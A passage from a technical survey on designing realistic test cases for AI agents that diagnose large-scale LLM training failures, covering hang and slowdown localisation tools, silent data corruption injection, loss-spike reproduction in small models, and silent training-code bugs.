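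The increase from 8 cases to CCL-D's 28 is limited evidence of improvement, because the two figures come from different months and Gu and colleagues don't report how many cases the tool missed. The average time to diagnose a hang fell from 47 hours to 6 minutes, which is too large a drop for an easier month to explain. Most of the cases came from fairly small jobs, though. Of the 36 cases in the two months, 16 were on jobs of at most 128 GPUs and only 3 on jobs of more than 2,048.

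FLARE has the best production test of the five because the test included healthy jobs. Cui and colleagues ran FLARE on 113 jobs submitted in one week and compared its verdicts with human labels. It reported 11 persistent slowdowns, of which 9 were real. The two false alarms came from a model that trained on images of different sizes and a recommendation model that ran partly on CPUs, so a test bed that always trains the same language model would not have produced them.

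The proportion of faulty jobs also affects how far engineers can trust an alarm, and a trial in which every job has a fault can't show this. In the test week, FLARE wrongly flagged two healthy jobs, or 1.9% of them. Over three months, Ant Group recorded 78 persistent slowdowns in 3,047 jobs, a much lower rate than in the test week. If FLARE caught all 78 and kept the same false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 57 healthy jobs, and only 58% of its alarms would be right. Cui and colleagues have since adjusted FLARE to avoid both kinds of false alarm.

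#### Weighting faults by how often they happen

Injection trials usually give each type of fault about the same weight, but in real training runs some types are much more common than others. Gu and colleagues report how often each of their six types occurred in a year of hangs and slowdowns at Ant Group. Hangs in which ranks called mismatched collectives were the most common, at about 37% of cases. Slow computation accounted for 31% and slow communication for 4%. The table applies these shares to their comparison of methods. It counts a tick as handling every case of that type, which is generous to the methods.

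| Method | Types handled, out of 6 | Share of a year's real cases |
|---|---|---|
| CCL-D | 6 | 100% |
| Comparing call stacks across ranks | 3 | 62% |
| C4D, Alibaba's monitoring tool | 2 | 12% |
| Testing the network in halves | 1 | 18% |
| NCCL's built-in status monitor | 1 | 7% |
| Greyhound | 1 | 4% |

C4D handles twice as many types of fault as testing the network in halves but covers fewer real cases. The ranking of agents could also depend on whether we count fault types or real cases, so a tester should publish a score for each type of fault. Anyone with their own failure records can then weight those scores by how often each type occurs in them.

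### How real faults differ

Most of the injected faults began at a chosen moment, affected one rank or machine and stayed until the test ended. Limiting the fault to one machine is fairly realistic. Wang cites ByteDance's experience that failures on several nodes at once are extremely rare, and that a job of about 9,600 GPUs typically has only one or two faulty nodes.

Separate failures can share a cause. Salpekar and colleagues attribute a growing number of drive failures at Meta to a firmware bug that made solid-state drives switch to read-only mode. After a few of these failures, a good engineer would suspect the firmware rather than investigate each drive from the beginning. Testing whether an agent does the same would require giving it a series of related incidents, which none of the trials did.

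Intermittent faults are much harder to inject well. In one ByteDance job, a defective GPU made every rank stall at almost the same moment, without an error message. Engineers reproduced the problem only after running GPT-2 training on several machines for more than six hours. Mycroft's random NCCL delay was one of the few intermittent faults in these trials. SCOUT looks for stragglers by repeating parts of the training step, so it would probably miss a fault that occurred only once. To avoid false alarms in production, CCL-D sensibly ignores brief slowdowns unless they recur.

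#### How big a slowdown to inject

The size of an injected slowdown can determine whether a tool detects it. Mycroft raises an alarm when throughput halves or the time between collectives doubles. CCL-D's usual threshold corresponds to a collective that takes about four times as long as normal. These tools easily detect larger slowdowns but raise no alarm for smaller ones. Wang's injected delay of 250 milliseconds was very large for an operation that took less than 1.6 milliseconds without a fault.

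Real slowdowns can be much smaller. FLARE detected one in a 256-GPU job where a developer had left a timer on, and removing the timer made the job 2.66% more efficient. A fault can also affect only part of a rank's communication. Deng and colleagues describe a job where a collective was occasionally slow because one of its four channels took 75 milliseconds instead of 30. The other three were normal, which suggested that the fault was in the GPU rather than the network. A tester should inject each slowdown at several sizes and report the smallest one the agent can find. Testing on hardware that has already degraded would be better still, as in Alibaba's straggler test of PrismLLM.

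#### Faults with no guilty rank, or two suspects

Some faults aren't caused by any particular rank. Of the 135 slowdowns that Cui and colleagues counted in three months at Ant Group, 78 were persistent slowdowns, which come from changes to code or configuration. If a developer adds a needless wait to the model's code, for example, every rank slows down equally. Most of the injected faults were caused by a particular rank, so an agent that always blamed a rank would lose few points. Any agent test should therefore include healthy jobs and software slowdowns like the two that Cui and colleagues injected.

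It can be hard to tell which side of a transfer caused a communication fault. If a network card has sent 100 chunks but only 60 transfers have finished, the sender's card may be faulty or the receiver may have failed. Mycroft can often tell which by also checking the receiver's counts. When Meta's tool produced a short list instead of a single server, this ambiguity was usually the reason. SCOUT had the same problem when Wang delayed a collective on rank 15, and could narrow the fault only to ranks 14 and 15.

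The tester knows which end of the pair they broke, but the evidence may not show it. If none of the agent's probes can identify the broken end, the answer key should accept the pair as a complete answer, because an agent that named the right end would only have guessed. If a probe could identify it, the agent should have to use that probe.

### The score an agent has to beat

A high score on clean faults shows that the telemetry contains enough evidence to locate the fault and that the method can extract it. An agent that can't find a rank frozen for ten minutes isn't ready for an intermittent fault. But specialized tools already do very well on clean faults, so a high score gives little reason to use an agent instead. An agent that found 95% of Meta's injected hangs would do worse than a fixed algorithm that needs only seconds.

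The agent and the tool it is compared with have to diagnose the same incidents, so a tester can't use Meta's 97.8% as the baseline for a different set of faults. Available baselines include SCOUT and FLARE, which are open source, and the program in PyTorch that compares Flight Recorder files. The agent and the tool should also see the same evidence. CCL-D reads counters from inside the communication code, and an agent that sees only the training log would be at a disadvantage unrelated to its reasoning.

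Engineers would probably let the agent use the tool, so the fairest comparison is between the tool alone and the agent with the tool's output. Suppose an agent had reviewed all 1,500 of Meta's cases and picked the right server from each of the 33 short lists, but rejected 3% of the tool's 1,467 correct answers. It would have had 1,456 cases right, or 97.1%, and Meta would have done better with the tool alone. Testers should therefore count separately how many of the tool's mistakes the agent corrects and how many of the tool's correct answers it rejects.

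An agent has more room to improve on the tools at explaining faults. Cui and colleagues counted 127 errors at Ant Group and listed 37 of them only as a faulty GPU of unknown cause. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that finding a deeper cause often takes other tools or manual work. When a large ByteDance job stopped, Mycroft identified the machines that might be responsible. Engineers then collected the call stacks from those machines, grouped the ones that matched, and found one rank stuck loading data while its tensor-parallel partners waited for it in a broadcast. Mycroft couldn't have found this because it monitors only communication, but an agent with access to the call stacks could have done the engineers' analysis.

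## Silent data corruption: injecting wrong arithmetic

The diagnosis tools in the previous section look for ranks that have stopped or slowed down, so they would miss a GPU that damages the model by returning wrong numbers at full speed. This fault, called silent data corruption (SDC), occurs naturally too rarely and unpredictably for testers to wait for it, so researchers deliberately produce wrong numbers in small training runs.

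### How a chip returns a wrong number

A defect in a processor can leave a wire permanently at 0 or 1. An adder with an output wire stuck at 0 still gives the right answer whenever that bit should be 0, so the error depends on the data. Other defects only make a circuit slightly slow. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a circuit may finish too late at some voltages and clock speeds and work normally at others. In both cases the chip continues with the wrong value and raises no error.

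Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, examined one such GPU at ByteDance. They trained the same small model on it 50 times with identical settings, and one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication whose correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰. The GPU nearly always returned that number but occasionally returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

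GPU memory stores error-correcting codes (ECC), extra bits that show whether data has changed since it was written. ECC can typically correct one flipped bit and detect two. It can't detect bad arithmetic, because the memory calculates the extra bits from the wrong result, so they match it. According to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026), ECC can also miss three or more flipped bits and errors on unprotected paths between components. Lei and colleagues found a single flipped bit in GPU memory that ECC should have caught but didn't.

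Other hardware monitoring doesn't help much either. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that temperatures and clock speeds looked normal and ECC error counts did not correlate with the corruption. Testing new GPUs isn't enough, because only a quarter of the cases were found before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use.

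### One flipped bit in a gradient

How much harm a flipped bit does depends on its position. Most large models train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If the stored exponent is *E* and the fraction bits hold the number *f*, the size of the value is

(1 + f/128) × 2^(E − 127)

A gradient near 0.0001 is about 1.64 × 2⁻¹⁴, so its stored exponent is 113, or 01110001 in binary. Flipping exponent bit *j*, counting from 0 on the right, multiplies the value by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if it was 1 (Xia, Xu and colleagues, *TrainSDC*, 2026).

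| Exponent bit flipped | Change | New stored exponent | Effect on the value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 1 | 121 | Multiplied by 256 | 0.0256 |
| 6 | 1 to 0 | 49 | Divided by 2⁶⁴ | About 5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 7 | 0 to 1 | 241 | Multiplied by 2¹²⁸ | About 3 × 10³⁴ |

Flipping a fraction bit never changes the value by more than half. Flipping the same exponent bit can be harmless in one number and disastrous in another. The number 3 has a stored exponent of 128, so flipping bit 6 of the exponent multiplies the number by 2⁶⁴ instead of dividing it.

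#### From one rank to all of them

The all-reduce then spreads the bad gradient to every copy of the model. In the Llama 3 405B layout, 128 copies average their gradients. If 127 contribute 0.0001 and the corrupted copy contributes 0.0256, the average is about 0.0003, which is wrong but probably harmless. If the corrupted copy contributes 3 × 10³⁴, the average is still above 10³².

Gradient clipping is supposed to limit the damage. It calculates the norm of all the gradients (the square root of the sum of their squares) and, if the norm is over a limit, scales every gradient down by the same factor. But the square of 10³² is too big for a 32-bit number, so the norm becomes infinity and the scaling factor becomes zero. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that this discards every GPU's work for that step, and the optimizer updates the model using only its running average of earlier gradients.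 They saw infinite norms in their experiments, which used a single GPU.

After the all-reduce, all copies of the model have the same bad gradient, so comparing their weights no longer shows where it came from. An engineer has to compare results from before the all-reduce or run the step again.

### Seven hosts at Meta

Seven hosts caused Meta's 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent data corruption, an average of more than five each, so a defective host can evidently interrupt training several times before anyone identifies it.

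In one of the SDC cases that Salpekar and colleagues describe, 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion, all in a single expert in one layer, suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers traced the parameters to the servers that held them, then used diagnostic tools to find the faulty host. In a job with several copies of the model, tracing would give a candidate in each copy, so it would only narrow the search.

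Meta also built a tool that runs the same short training job separately on many servers. Healthy servers can normally give slightly different results, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The engineers removed this variation by turning off some attention optimizations and making the software always choose the same algorithms. Healthy servers then produce identical checkpoints, and any server with a different checkpoint is suspect.

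### Four ways to study the damage

The most realistic way to study silent data corruption (SDC) is to train on hardware known to be defective, as Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) did in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the circuits of a GPU and copied the resulting errors into training runs. Altenbernd and colleagues changed bits in individual GPU instructions, and Xia and colleagues flipped bits in finished tensors, the arrays of numbers passed between operations.

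| Study | Source of the errors | Models and hardware | How often errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Defective nodes | 16- and 32-layer models similar to Llama 3 8B, and fine-tuning of Mistral 7B, each on one node | Whenever the hardware failed |
| Tyagi and colleagues | Simulated circuits | 124 and 355 million parameters on 16 H100 GPUs | 0.1% to 100% of steps |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | GPU instructions | 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on one L40S GPU | 0.1% to 100% of steps |
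| Xia and colleagues | Tensors | 124 and 135 million parameters, then 0.6 and 1 billion on six A100 GPUs | 0.1% or 1% of steps on the small models, almost every step on the larger ones |

#### Defective nodes

Ma and colleagues took 15 nodes that had failed a cloud platform's tests, paired each with a healthy node, and trained the same model on both. They used a compiler that made healthy nodes produce bit-identical results, so any difference between the two nodes' results came from silent data corruption.

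These errors were real, but the researchers couldn't choose where or when they happened. In one experiment, three of the nodes produced none. Measuring the errors also changed how often they occurred. One node rarely made errors when the researchers compared results after every part of a layer, but it had wrong gradients at every step when they compared only once per step. They think the extra comparisons kept the chips less busy. The nodes were also on loan and had to go back for repair, so nobody can repeat the experiments on the same hardware in the same condition.

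#### Simulated circuits

A circuit simulator lets researchers choose the exact defect and calculate its effects. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in a data-centre GPU gate by gate. This took more than three million hours of simulator time, even though they included only two of the GPU's processor blocks and ran only 63 tiny programs. Simulating a whole training run this way would take far too long.

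Tyagi and colleagues collected over 6,000 error patterns from simulated parts of an H100 and applied them to tensors during 7,664 real training runs. The patterns are realistic, but the researchers had to choose how often a defect acts and which layer it affects. Most testers couldn't repeat the simulation because it requires the detailed design of NVIDIA's chip, but they could use the patterns if NVIDIA published them.

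#### Instructions and tensors

Altenbernd and colleagues used NVBit, a tool that adds code to GPU programs as they run, to flip a bit in an input just before a matrix-multiply instruction and restore it afterwards. The error then spread through the real computation as a hardware error would. A tester can choose the bit, the instruction and the step. But the method covers only matrix multiplication, and Zheng and colleagues first detected errors in an ordinary matrix multiplication on only about 17% of their GPUs.

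Flipping bits in tensors is the easiest method because it needs no special tools and works on any layer. Xia and colleagues flipped four random bits in each of up to 100,000 randomly chosen elements. Real errors are less random. Lei and colleagues found one GPU whose wrong results came mostly in groups of four neighbours, at regular intervals across the output. They used this pattern to trace the fault to a single matrix unit. An agent wouldn't get that clue from randomly scattered errors.

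### What the wrong numbers did

In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, only flipping exponent bits had a measurable effect. Flipping bit 3 or 4 raised the final loss, and flipping bit 5, 6 or 7 produced NaN. Nearly all the harm to the loss came from faults in the backward pass. These raised the gradient norm from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹ or to infinity, which faults in the forward pass never did.

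The injection rate mattered just as much. After 1,000 steps of training, the 60-million-parameter model had a final loss of 4.30 without faults. The loss was 7.38 with one of the more harmful faults injected at every step, 4.77 at one step in ten, 4.33 at one in a hundred, and 4.30 at one in a thousand. In runs of 10,000 steps, a fault occurred about once every hundred steps and lasted one to five steps. The faults raised the loss from 3.50 to 3.61 on the smallest model and from 3.26 to 3.34 on the largest, equivalent to losing 3,000 to 4,000 steps of training.

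Xia and colleagues distinguished a fault's immediate effect from the effect that remained at the end. Among faults in the forward pass, those in the queries and keys moved the loss least at first but left the largest final deviation. Queries and keys determine how strongly each token attends to the others. Attention turns their products into weights that add up to one, so even a huge error can only redirect attention. The loss therefore barely moves, but the model learns from the misdirected attention. Faults in the values, the information that attention passes on, caused bigger jumps in the loss, but these later faded.

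The final deviation may not be permanent. The runs on the small models lasted only 800 to 950 steps after the first possible fault, and with faults in 1% of steps, the last fault may have come shortly before the end. The result still held when the researchers changed the layer, the injection rate and the number of corrupted elements.

On Ma and colleagues' defective nodes, the damage was usually small. On the worst node, 2.9% of the values from the attention layers were wrong, but on several others fewer than one in a hundred million were. The error in the gradients was never more than 5.1% of their norm. In pre-training, the loss on every defective node looked the same as on the healthy ones, but the weights gradually drifted away from those on the healthy nodes. One node made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift quickly.

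Fine-tuning was riskier. On a reading-comprehension task, several defective nodes produced loss spikes, which also have many other causes. Training usually recovered, but one model had a spike near the end and scored 0% on the test, compared with 90.8% for the model trained on a healthy node.

### Where the studies disagree

The clearest disagreement is about which part of training is most vulnerable. Altenbernd and colleagues found that the forward pass was fairly robust, but Tyagi and colleagues found that faults in its outputs were among the most harmful. They also tested the two halves of the backward pass separately, and found that faults in the gradients of the weights did little damage, while the gradients passed back from layer to layer were as vulnerable as the forward pass.

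The number of corrupted values may explain part of this. In Xia and colleagues' tests on the larger models, protecting only the backward pass removed 95 to 98% of the final deviation when each fault corrupted ten elements. Errors in the backward pass therefore caused most of the deviation, as in Altenbernd and colleagues' results. With 100,000 corrupted elements, keeping training stable required protecting the forward pass too. The number of GPUs could also matter. Tyagi and colleagues averaged weight gradients over 16 GPUs, which diluted errors from the faulty one, but Altenbernd and colleagues used only one GPU.

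The studies also differ on what a typical error looks like. In Tung and colleagues' circuit simulations, exponent bits were the least likely to flip, and fewer than 40% of the ordinary bit-flip errors involved only one bit. NaN and infinity made up about 1% of all errors. But flipping four random bits in a bfloat16 number changes at least one exponent bit 96% of the time, so random flips produce far too many of the most harmful errors. Tyagi and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Tung's, gave single-bit flips the most weight, which doesn't fit Tung's figures.

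Half of the errors in Tung and colleagues' simulations replaced the correct value with zero, which a few bit flips would almost never do. Some of these zeros may come from the simulation's setup, because the output memory started out full of zeros and a zero remained if a defect stopped a result from being written. In a real job, the memory might contain an old result instead, which would look much more plausible.

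### A clean twin for scoring

A small deterministic run is useful for testing an agent mainly because the tester can compare it with an otherwise identical run that has no fault. Altenbernd and colleagues ran each experiment with and without the fault, using the same random seed and data order. Without a fault, the two sets of weights stayed identical, so any difference came from the injection. The tester knows which bit, operation and step were at fault, and can measure the damage from each injection. With the 60-million-parameter model, 1,000 steps take about 16 minutes on one GPU.

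The twin is exact only if the whole run is deterministic. Xia and colleagues' clean runs differed slightly from one another, so they counted a deviation as meaningful only if it was larger than any difference between clean runs. A tester who used the same threshold could miss the subtlest faults.

The agent shouldn't get the clean twin, because engineers on a real cluster don't have one. They have to create a reference by rerunning the step on other hardware, and the agent should have to do the same.

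#### Making the fault behave like hardware

A tester should choose new random times for the faults in each rerun, because an injector with a fixed schedule produces the same error at the same step every time, as a software bug would. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs from the same checkpoint at ByteDance. The first two had loss spikes and the next two didn't, which led the engineers to suspect silent data corruption. In later runs the spikes returned at completely different steps, which supported the suspicion. The fault should also stay with the physical GPU, so that it moves to a different rank if the agent swaps two nodes.

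Hardware diagnostics find nothing wrong with a GPU whose fault is injected in software. In this respect, injected SDC is more realistic than the other injected faults, because diagnostics often miss real SDC too. The vendor's tests found only two of the eight defective machines that Lei and colleagues checked. An agent that rules out a GPU because it passed such a test makes a mistake that engineers could also make.

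Testers could also corrupt integers, which none of the three injection studies in the table did. In one ByteDance case, a GPU miscounted the tokens going to each expert, and the job later crashed because two arrays had different sizes. The code at the crash site was correct, but the error message made it look faulty. Reproducing this failure would be a good test of whether an agent considers hardware before rewriting working code.

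#### Injected and natural rates

Natural silent data corruption is much rarer than the injected kind. In 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, Lei and colleagues detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, about one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have an incident about every five days, and a single GPU would have one about every 220 years. Altenbernd and colleagues often injected a fault every ten seconds or so, and describe their rates as stress tests.

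A high error rate is less unrealistic for a GPU that is already defective. Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had exposed their faulty GPUs, and the share of replays with an error ranged from 100% down to one in a hundred million. High injection rates cover only the easy end of that range. At the lower rates, a short run on a small model may show no symptom, as with the fault that Altenbernd and colleagues injected once in a thousand steps.

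Only three of the 18 ByteDance incidents caused a visible training failure. A test that begins with a loss spike or NaN therefore leaves out most SDC. Small models may also show misleading symptoms. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study on defective hardware, reports NaN when training larger models.

### The guilty GPU among thousands

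Most of these experiments used one or a few GPUs, and the researchers already knew which one was faulty. On a cluster, the main problem is finding the faulty GPU. Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter to do this, and ByteDance has used it in 40 incidents. It reruns the original job deterministically from a recent checkpoint, but splits the data-parallel copies of the model into two halves and gives both the same data. The two halves should produce identical results, so SDCHunter compares short fingerprints of the tensors that pass between pipeline stages. A mismatch shows which stage contains the fault. SDCHunter then reruns the suspicious group of GPUs alongside a healthy group, finds the first tensor that differs, and traces it to a GPU.

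Silent data corruption is difficult to reproduce in a small test. Zheng and colleagues found that cutting a job from 128 GPUs to 64 changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did, because the training software chose different ways to divide and combine the work. They also chose not to diagnose faults with a smaller model, because it might lack the operations and values that trigger the error. Checking every operation would locate a fault precisely, but it made training take almost eight times as long. Heavy monitoring also made the errors less frequent on two of their GPUs.

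Rare errors make the search harder still. The faulty GPU that Lei and colleagues describe spoiled one training run in 50. At that rate, an agent would need about 149 runs on the right GPU to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Another ByteDance method described by Lei and colleagues divides the machines into groups in two different ways and looks for the machine that belongs to a failing group both times. If each rerun had a 2% chance of exposing the fault, both reruns would expose it in only one of every 2,500 attempts.

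A tester could reproduce some of this difficulty in a 16-GPU job like Tyagi and colleagues' by making one GPU faulty and having the agent find it. The tester would need to limit the agent's reruns and make the fault intermittent enough that a single clean result didn't prove a GPU healthy. Even then, the agent could test each of the 16 GPUs separately, which is rarely practical for engineers with thousands of GPUs.

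## Producing loss spikes and silent training bugs in small models

Defective hardware, odd data, too high a learning rate and mistakes in the training code can all cause loss spikes, so an agent that investigates a spike has to choose between several explanations. A tester can create all of these causes on one server, and can also recreate bugs that damage a model without causing a spike.

### High learning rates in place of size

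The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* that raising it can make small models fail in two ways that engineers had previously seen in large ones. They tried rates from 0.0003 to 0.3.

One is the growth of attention logits. An attention logit is the score that the model gets by multiplying a query *q* by a key *k*, each a list of *d* numbers:

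z = (q · k)/√d

The softmax function gives each token a weight proportional to e^z, where z is the token's logit. A token whose logit is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. At high learning rates, the logits can grow until the model attends to a single token and training fails.

The other problem affects the output logits, the scores for every possible next token. In a model with only 2.4 million parameters, these logits drifted to very negative values towards the end of training.

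Engineers had fixed the first problem in large models by normalizing the queries and keys, and the second by adding "z-loss", a penalty on drifting output logits. Both fixes also worked in the small models, which suggests that the problems were the same at both scales. A tester can therefore cause either problem in a small model by removing its fix and raising the learning rate.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) warns that experiments on small models can't by themselves show whether a result holds at larger scale. Wortsman and colleagues tested one prediction on a larger model. Every run whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 had diverged, and the trend across smaller models implied that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would exceed that value at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it diverged. This is good evidence for the method, though many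 current models are far larger.

### Fast spikes and delayed failures

Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence and left out fast loss spikes, which other researchers have since produced. Many of these spikes involve Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Adam divides each update by the square root of *v*, a running average of the squared gradient *g*:

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

With β₂ = 0.999 this average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, and with 0.95 roughly the last 20. If a gradient grows tenfold and stays there, then ten steps later the update is about 4.9 times its normal size with β₂ = 0.999, but only 1.1 times with 0.95, assuming Adam's usual smoothing of the gradient itself. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports seven spikes in a 10-million-parameter model with β₂ = 0.999, and shows that lowering β₂ reduced them.

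A tester can choose when the spike happens by increasing the batch size and learning rate together partway through training. *COPUS* (2026), which describes a system that changes the batch size automatically, reports that spikes occurred at these moments because Adam's average still reflected the old gradients. The spikes lasted only a few steps.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, trained models that looked healthy for most of the run and then deteriorated permanently. Drifting output logits and rounding together caused the failure. In exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax weights. But between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so logits of 500 and 501 both become 500. The second token should be 2.7 times as likely as the first, but rounding makes them equally likely. In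 28-million-parameter models, storing and computing the output layer entirely in bfloat16 made the failure happen earlier, while computing it in 32-bit precision prevented it with all five random seeds.

Rounding errors in attention can also destabilize training. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced a known failure of FlashAttention in a small GPT-2 model on four A100 GPUs. They recorded the order of the batches in a failing run and reused that order in every later run. Then they changed one computation at a time. Using FlashAttention in the second layer alone was enough to make the loss explode, and computing the attention output in 32-bit precision stabilized training.

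This is a better test case than an extreme learning rate, because the agent can't find the answer in the configuration file and has to run similar experiments. But the failure must occur before the test ends. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 450-million-parameter model that behaved normally for 25 billion tokens before its gradient norm grew a thousandfold, without any NaNs. A tester could save a checkpoint shortly before the growth begins and start each agent there.

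### Bad data and the limits of small models

Bad data is the easiest cause to inject. The tester can replace part of a batch with random tokens, or repeat one token across the whole context, as in the data behind Mellum2's early spikes. But whether a natural batch causes a spike depends heavily on the model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes two models trained on identical batches at every step with the same peak learning rate. The 3.7-billion-parameter model had 225 spikes on the path to its final version, and the 36-billion-parameter model had 30.

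Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues found that skipping the batches that triggered fast spikes only delayed the next spikes. In one extreme case, replacing a single word of context with a comma cut the loss on the next token from 610 to 12.7. The text was ordinary, so blaming the data would have been misleading. A tester who injects bad data should first check that it also raises the loss of a stable model.

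| Trouble | Smallest example in these studies | Counterpart in a large run |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of attention logits | 10 million parameters, with the logits forced up | A 22-billion-parameter vision model |
| Drift of output logits | 2.4 million parameters | Google's PaLM |
| Fast spikes linked to Adam | 10 million parameters | Similar spikes, often with no confirmed cause |
| Rounding errors in FlashAttention | 12-layer GPT-2 | Similar failures, not traced to the same error |
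| Spikes that return after repeated restarts | None | *K2-Horizon*'s 375-billion-parameter model |

Small models can reproduce several mechanisms that cause loss spikes, but a particular spike in a large run may have a different cause. Many of the small experiments also need unusual settings. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues often used a learning rate of 0.1, about 700 times the peak rate of the largest K2-Horizon model, and they acknowledge that their findings may not fully transfer. Fast spikes largely disappeared when they gave the normalization layers adjustable scales, which many modern models have.

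Depth may matter too. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) found no spikes in models with fewer than 10 layers. But the 10-million-parameter model with seven spikes had only eight layers, so that threshold isn't universal.

The most puzzling example from K2-Horizon began near step 199,555, when the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The engineers resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there or within four steps. Resuming from step 196,000 got training past this point, but more spikes followed, and the job resumed from one later checkpoint more than forty times. The report doesn't identify a cause, so a tester can imitate the loss curve but has no known fault to inject.

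### TrainCheck and bugs that leave the loss looking normal

In 2022, a bug affected the training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on 384 GPUs. Some small layers had a copy on every tensor-parallel rank, and these copies should have stayed identical. The optimizer clipped their gradients on only the first rank, so the copies slowly drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed the bug for 10 days.

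Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, reproduced this bug on a much smaller model with eight ranks. After 4,000 steps, merging the copies raised the validation loss by about 3%. Their tool, TrainCheck, looks for such bugs by learning rules that healthy training obeys:

1. It records function calls and changes to the model and optimizer while known-good example programs run.
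2. It proposes rules from general templates, keeps those that fit the recordings, and works out when each applies. For BLOOM, the rule is that weights must match across tensor-parallel ranks if the layer isn't split between them.
3. It checks the rules during a new run and reports any violation.

*Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) gives another example of a rule, that an optimizer step should change the parameters. Learning these rules doesn't require a large cluster. TrainCheck inferred the BLOOM rule from a two-GPU run and caught the reproduced bug one step after the faulty clipping began.

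To test TrainCheck, Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors, six from their study of 88 documented cases and 14 from GitHub issues, Stack Overflow and social media. The tool caught 18, all within one training step of the fault. Its reports identified the exact cause of 10 and came close for the other 8. Detectors that watched the loss, accuracy and gradient norm together caught only two. The researchers also ran the fixed version of each program, so that false alarms on correct code wouldn't count as detections.

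TrainCheck missed two of the 20 cases, a miscalculated number of training steps and a bug confined to the code that saves checkpoints. It tracks neither, and it doesn't try to detect poor choices of learning rate. The 20 cases included only bugs the researchers could reproduce, so the 90% detection rate isn't an estimate for all silent bugs. TrainCheck also helped find six new silent bugs in popular training libraries.

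Averages can also miss problems in reinforcement learning. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small experiment that reproduced a pattern seen in production, in which the most extreme updates grew after the model used tools while average loss and reward stayed stable. The experiments were too short and limited to establish how often this happens.

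### Turning a fixed bug into a test case

A bug that developers have already fixed comes with a known cause and a natural control. The tester runs the version of the library from just before the fix, writes a short script that triggers the bug, and checks that the symptom disappears in the fixed version. Several of TrainCheck's 20 errors need only two GPUs to reproduce. For example, PyTorch's data-parallel wrapper normally averages gradients across ranks. If the training code calls the wrapped model directly, the gradients aren't averaged and each rank silently trains a different model.

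An agent should have access to the whole training program, because most of these bugs are outside the model. *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a tool for checking PyTorch models before training, examined 18 errors that TrainCheck's developers had released. Fifteen were in places that a model checker cannot examine, such as the data loader, the compiler or communication between GPUs. The tool flagged both bugs that its developers ported, and it did not flag the fixed version of either.

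*TTrace* (2025) is another source of cases. It compares the intermediate results of a distributed program with those of a trusted reference, and it detected 11 known and 3 new silent bugs in Megatron-LM.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes SilentTrain Bench, which already gives agents tasks of this kind. The agent receives a complete repository with one silent bug, such as an epoch that finishes without processing any data. It has to reproduce the bug, fix it and run a command that shows the fix works. A hidden test checks the repaired code, so a convincing explanation isn't enough to pass. But the agent knows from the start that the code is wrong, whereas on a cluster it would first have to rule out problems with the data and hardware.

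Another weakness of public bugs is that an agent may remember the GitHub discussion or find it online. The tester should remove issue numbers, block access to the original report and, if possible, move the bug into different code.

### One spike with three possible causes

A good test would produce the same loss spike from bad data, a high learning rate or a faulty GPU, and ask the agent to identify the cause. One server with eight GPUs is enough, since the training job uses four and leaves four for experiments.

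The learning-rate spike should come first because its timing is the hardest to control. In experiments by Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, a 162-million-parameter model trained at a peak learning rate of 0.15 spiked in about one step in 1,100. The tester picks one spike, such as a rise in loss from 3.6 to 6.0, and matches the other two spikes to it.

For the bad-data version, the tester replaces part of that step's batch with random tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the average loss on random text is at least ln(50,000), or 10.8. Replacing a third of the batch would therefore raise the loss to at least

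(2/3) × 3.6 + (1/3) × 10.8 = 6.0

so a third is the most the tester should need. For the hardware version, the tester corrupts results on one physical GPU at random times, using the methods for injecting silent data corruption, and keeps a run whose spike is about the right height.

All three versions should have the same high learning rate, or the agent could find the answer in the settings. The tester can keep that rate from causing spikes in the data and hardware versions by giving the normalization layers in those two versions adjustable scales. This change made all five matched runs by Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues train smoothly.

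| Evidence | Bad data | Learning rate | Faulty GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step with a high loss | The step that reads the bad batch | The step after an oversized update | Either |
| Ranks affected first | Those that read the bad text | Usually all | One |
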